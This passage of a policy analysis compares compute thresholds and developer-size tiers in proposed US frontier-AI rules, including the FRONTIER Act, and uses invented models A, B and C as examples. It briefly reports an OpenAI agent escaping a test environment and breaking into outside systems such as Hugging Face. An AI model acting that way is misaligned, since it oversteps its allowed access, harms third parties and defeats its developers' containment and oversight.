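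Kumar and Manning also tested thresholds that move with the largest model's compute. With the threshold at a tenth of that compute, the median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year will exceed it from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. A regulator could plan its staffing around those numbers, though the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35.

With Gemini Ultra as the largest model, such a threshold would be 5×10^24 FLOP, and model A would be just above it. With Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5×10^26, the threshold would be 5×10^25, which covers model C but not A or B. Kumar and Manning point out that a moving threshold makes sense if a model is dangerous because it is ahead of all others. But if a certain level of ability is dangerous regardless of who else has it, the threshold shouldn't rise just because larger models exist.

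### Two other sets of tiers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave compute a larger role in a four-level table it published in 2023. The levels are modelled partly on the AI company Anthropic's safety levels. The first two depend only on capabilities. The third has a compute trigger of 10^26 FLOP as well as a capability trigger, such as substantially increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse. The fourth level's triggers are 10^27 FLOP and the potential to lead to AI that can do all economically valuable mental work as well as a human expert.

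The Future of Life Institute advised, in its recommendations on the US Senate's plans for AI, that meeting any one threshold should be enough to bring a system under extra scrutiny. If the table works the same way, C belongs at the third level regardless of its capabilities, while the levels of A and B depend on what they can do.

At the third level, a national authority must approve the developer's safety plan before training, and the developer must later show numerically that the risk of major harm is below an authorised limit. At the fourth level, an international agency must certify a formal proof that the model is safe. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 27 models would need such a proof by the end of 2028 because of their compute alone. Unlike the 2024 bill, the table conflicts with GovAI's rule about crude measures.

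Anthony Aguirre's 2025 scheme, in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, hardly uses compute to sort models. Its first four tiers depend on how many of three qualities (autonomy, generality and intelligence) a system has to a strong degree. No requirements apply to a system with none. A system with two must be registered before training and pass independent safety audits. A system with all three needs approval before training begins.

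The tiers sometimes rank systems oddly. In Aguirre's own examples, GPT-4 is strong only in generality, which puts it in the second-lowest tier. MuZero, a program that learns to play games, is strong in both generality and intelligence, so it ranks higher and would need registration, although few people would consider it the more dangerous of the two.

Compute appears only in the top tier, which would ban training a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, or running one at more than 10^20 operations per second, until an international agreement lifted the cap. The second limit applies to inference compute, which the Center's levels do not cover. Aguirre also counts the compute of any larger model used to train a smaller one, so a developer could not use distillation to avoid the cap. Models A, B and C are all below the training cap, but the 27 models forecast above it for 2028 would be illegal.

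## Bills in Congress: one compute line, with other tests above it

Members of Congress have mostly proposed a single compute threshold, the 10^26 operations used in President Biden's executive order. Senate bills usually base a developer's duties above that threshold on some test of the model itself. The House FRONTIER Act, the most clearly graduated of the bills, bases them on the size of the company instead.

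### The Senate proposals

| Proposal | Date | Sponsors | Models covered | What decides the duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework on extreme AI risks | April 2024 | Romney, Reed, Moran, King | Above 10^26 operations, and either general-purpose or meant for fields such as bioengineering | Assessed risk, through tiered licences |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | December 2024 | The same four and Hassan | Much the same | A government evaluation and a review before release |
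| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Above 10^26 operations | All covered developers must join one testing programme |
| Secure AI Development Act | July 2026 | Warner | Frontier models | Testing before deployment |
| MONITOR Act | December 2026 | Schiff | Advanced AI models | A licensing decision before release |

The April 2024 framework graded its licences by risk. A developer above the threshold would have needed a licence before releasing a model, and an evaluation would have determined how widely it could share the model. A low-risk model could have been released with open weights, while a riskier one might have been limited to vetted customers. GovAI's proposal grades duties in much the same way.

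The bill that followed in December, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have set up a safety review office in the Department of Commerce to evaluate models and review them before deployment. To be covered, a model must also be accessible to users in the United States. That condition is awkward to apply to a model still in training, although the bill counts a company as a developer as soon as it takes steps to start the training run. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would send Congress any recommended changes to the definition, based on advances in what models can do, but moving the threshold would take another statute.

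A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test covered models. A developer could not deploy such a model, even as open source, without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would attack each model with methods at least as strong as the jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) it expected in practice, then give the developer a formal risk report. Model C and a model with ten times its compute would both have to go through the same programme.

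Several more proposals followed in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face. The agent ran on two OpenAI models, one an internal prototype. Senator Mark Warner introduced his testing bill the same day (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Hawley and Blumenthal were also pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

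Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), returns to the idea of licensing. OpenAI openly supported licences for powerful models in 2023, but political opinion then turned against them, according to the CSIS report *Toward a Federal Framework*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The bill relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that examine a developer's models and safeguards.

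### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The House bill grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. The lower of the draft's two categories of developer required $50 million in revenue (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*), and the higher required more than $500 million (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)). Groups from industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft.

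On 23 July the two introduced a narrower bill with four other members, two from each party. It has three categories, and the upper two take account of spending as well as revenue. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has these tiers. The dollar amounts are totals over the previous 36 months and include the developer's affiliates.

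| Tier | Test | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay a fee; report regularly on risks from internal use |
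| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tier below, so a very large developer needs both an auditor and a verification organisation. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety framework, which must meet minimum federal requirements. The verification organisation judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough.

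Its standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Assessors could measure a model against this definition, but weighing a small chance of mass death against years of ordinary usefulness would still take a lot of judgement.

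The bill's strongest power, which applies to all three tiers, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on any frontier model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. A provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, would need only a preliminary determination. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for breaking the bill's reporting rules.

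The regulator could raise the compute and dollar thresholds but not lower them. Yet the bill tells the regulator to take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account, and those are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. Congress would have to amend the law to cover efficient models that fell below the line.

Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the July bill on 19 November 2026 (Targeted News Service). The July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and that Obernolte has not formally joined it. The revised version still relies on verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.

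Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, a rival House draft, to be the strongest of the new bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal standards. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve or set bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models". If those inputs included training compute, an obvious candidate, the government would restrict compute directly, as under the training permits in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill. The FRONTIER Act uses compute only to decide who is covered.

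### Where models A, B and C fall

Models A and B are below the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold, so their developers have no duties under the bill for these models, however rich they are. The bill also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so further training could push either model over the threshold. B would cross it if its developer used another 6.4×10^25 operations on such training, about 1.8 times the compute of its original run. A would need additional training of about 15 times its original compute.

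Model C is above the threshold, but its compute says nothing more about which tier its developer belongs in. Here are four invented companies that have each trained an identical copy of C:

| Developer of model C | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $20 million | $600 million | Frontier |
| Growing company | $300 million | $3 billion | Large |
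| Technology giant | $60 billion | $40 billion | Very large |
| Research laboratory with no sales | $0 | $12 billion | Frontier |

The startup can easily afford the roughly $250 million that training C would cost. If it spent just under $1 billion on a single run and nothing else, it could train a model with about four times C's compute and still be in the bottom tier.

### The case for grading by developer

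Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the White House on AI in 2025, has pointed out that compute is a cost, which companies try to cut. A threshold based on training compute therefore measures something that developers are always working to reduce, even when they aren't trying to avoid regulation. Total spending is probably steadier, because a developer that halves the cost of a training run is likely to spend the savings on more experiments to keep up with competitors doing the same.

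In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as companies, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development. They argue in part that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves, including its security, its testing, and how its staff use unreleased models, and that no single model's training compute captures these things. The Hugging Face break-in is an example. It happened during a test and involved a prototype that OpenAI had not released, so a rule that applied only when a company put a model on sale would have come too late.

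A test of the company also avoids some measurement problems. Because the company's duties cover all of its frontier models, a regulator does not have to decide whether two versions of a model count as one, or how to treat a model that becomes much more capable with extra inference compute. It also puts the most expensive duties on the companies best able to pay for them.

State law already works partly this way. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 requires every developer above a threshold of 10^26 operations to publish information about new models and report serious incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework.

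### The case against

The obvious objection is that having a poorer owner doesn't make a model safer. In the table, the startup's copy of C has the same capabilities as the giant's, and the startup may well have weaker security. Yet only the giant must have someone judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

The bottom tier also demands little. A frontier developer's report must include any risk assessments it carried out under its safety framework, but only large developers have to write a framework. The startup could therefore comply without testing C for dangerous capabilities, whereas GovAI would have used the compute threshold to trigger those tests. The government could still issue an emergency order against the startup, but without an auditor or a verification organisation, it would mostly depend on incident reports, intelligence or tips from the public to learn of a problem.

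Revenue is a particularly weak test because some laboratories raise billions from investors before they sell anything. Safe Superintelligence, valued at $32 billion according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, was founded with the plan of releasing no product until it had built superintelligence. Under SB 53, a laboratory with no sales can never count as large, however much it spends. The June draft of the federal bill would have excluded such a laboratory entirely, because even the lowest category had a revenue test.

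The FRONTIER Act fixes only part of this. It covers a laboratory without sales once the laboratory crosses 10^26 operations, but the laboratory stays in the bottom tier because the higher tiers require both revenue and spending. The research laboratory in the table therefore has the same duties as the startup, despite spending 20 times as much. Removing the revenue tests would put it in the top tier. This change seems unlikely to hurt small companies, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI development can pay for an annual audit whether or not it has customers.

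A spending threshold also has problems. The bill counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a company just below a threshold could cross it by hiring more safety staff. Companies might also disagree with the regulator about which salaries and chip purchases count as AI development, and private companies do not publish detailed accounts. The registration statement must list a developer's owners, addresses and contacts, but not its spending or training compute. Unless the regulator asked for those figures separately, it would have little basis for checking whether a company had put itself in the right tier.

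Obernolte's office calls the bill "risk-based" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That description fits the emergency orders, which depend on a finding of danger, better than the tiers. The tiers mainly reflect what a company can afford, and they track risk only to the extent that the biggest spenders build the most dangerous models, as they probably do now. That link would weaken if distillation or better algorithms let smaller companies catch up cheaply.

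Even in this bill, a company's size matters only after one of its models has crossed the compute threshold. A company could spend $20 billion on AI and have no duties under the bill if each of its models stayed below 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger could cover such a company. Most drafters have preferred to keep the compute threshold as well, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose August 2026 blueprint also uses 10^26. Keeping the threshold spares companies that spend heavily on AI without building frontier models, such as a carmaker working on self-driving software, but it means that coverage still depends first on the same crude measure.
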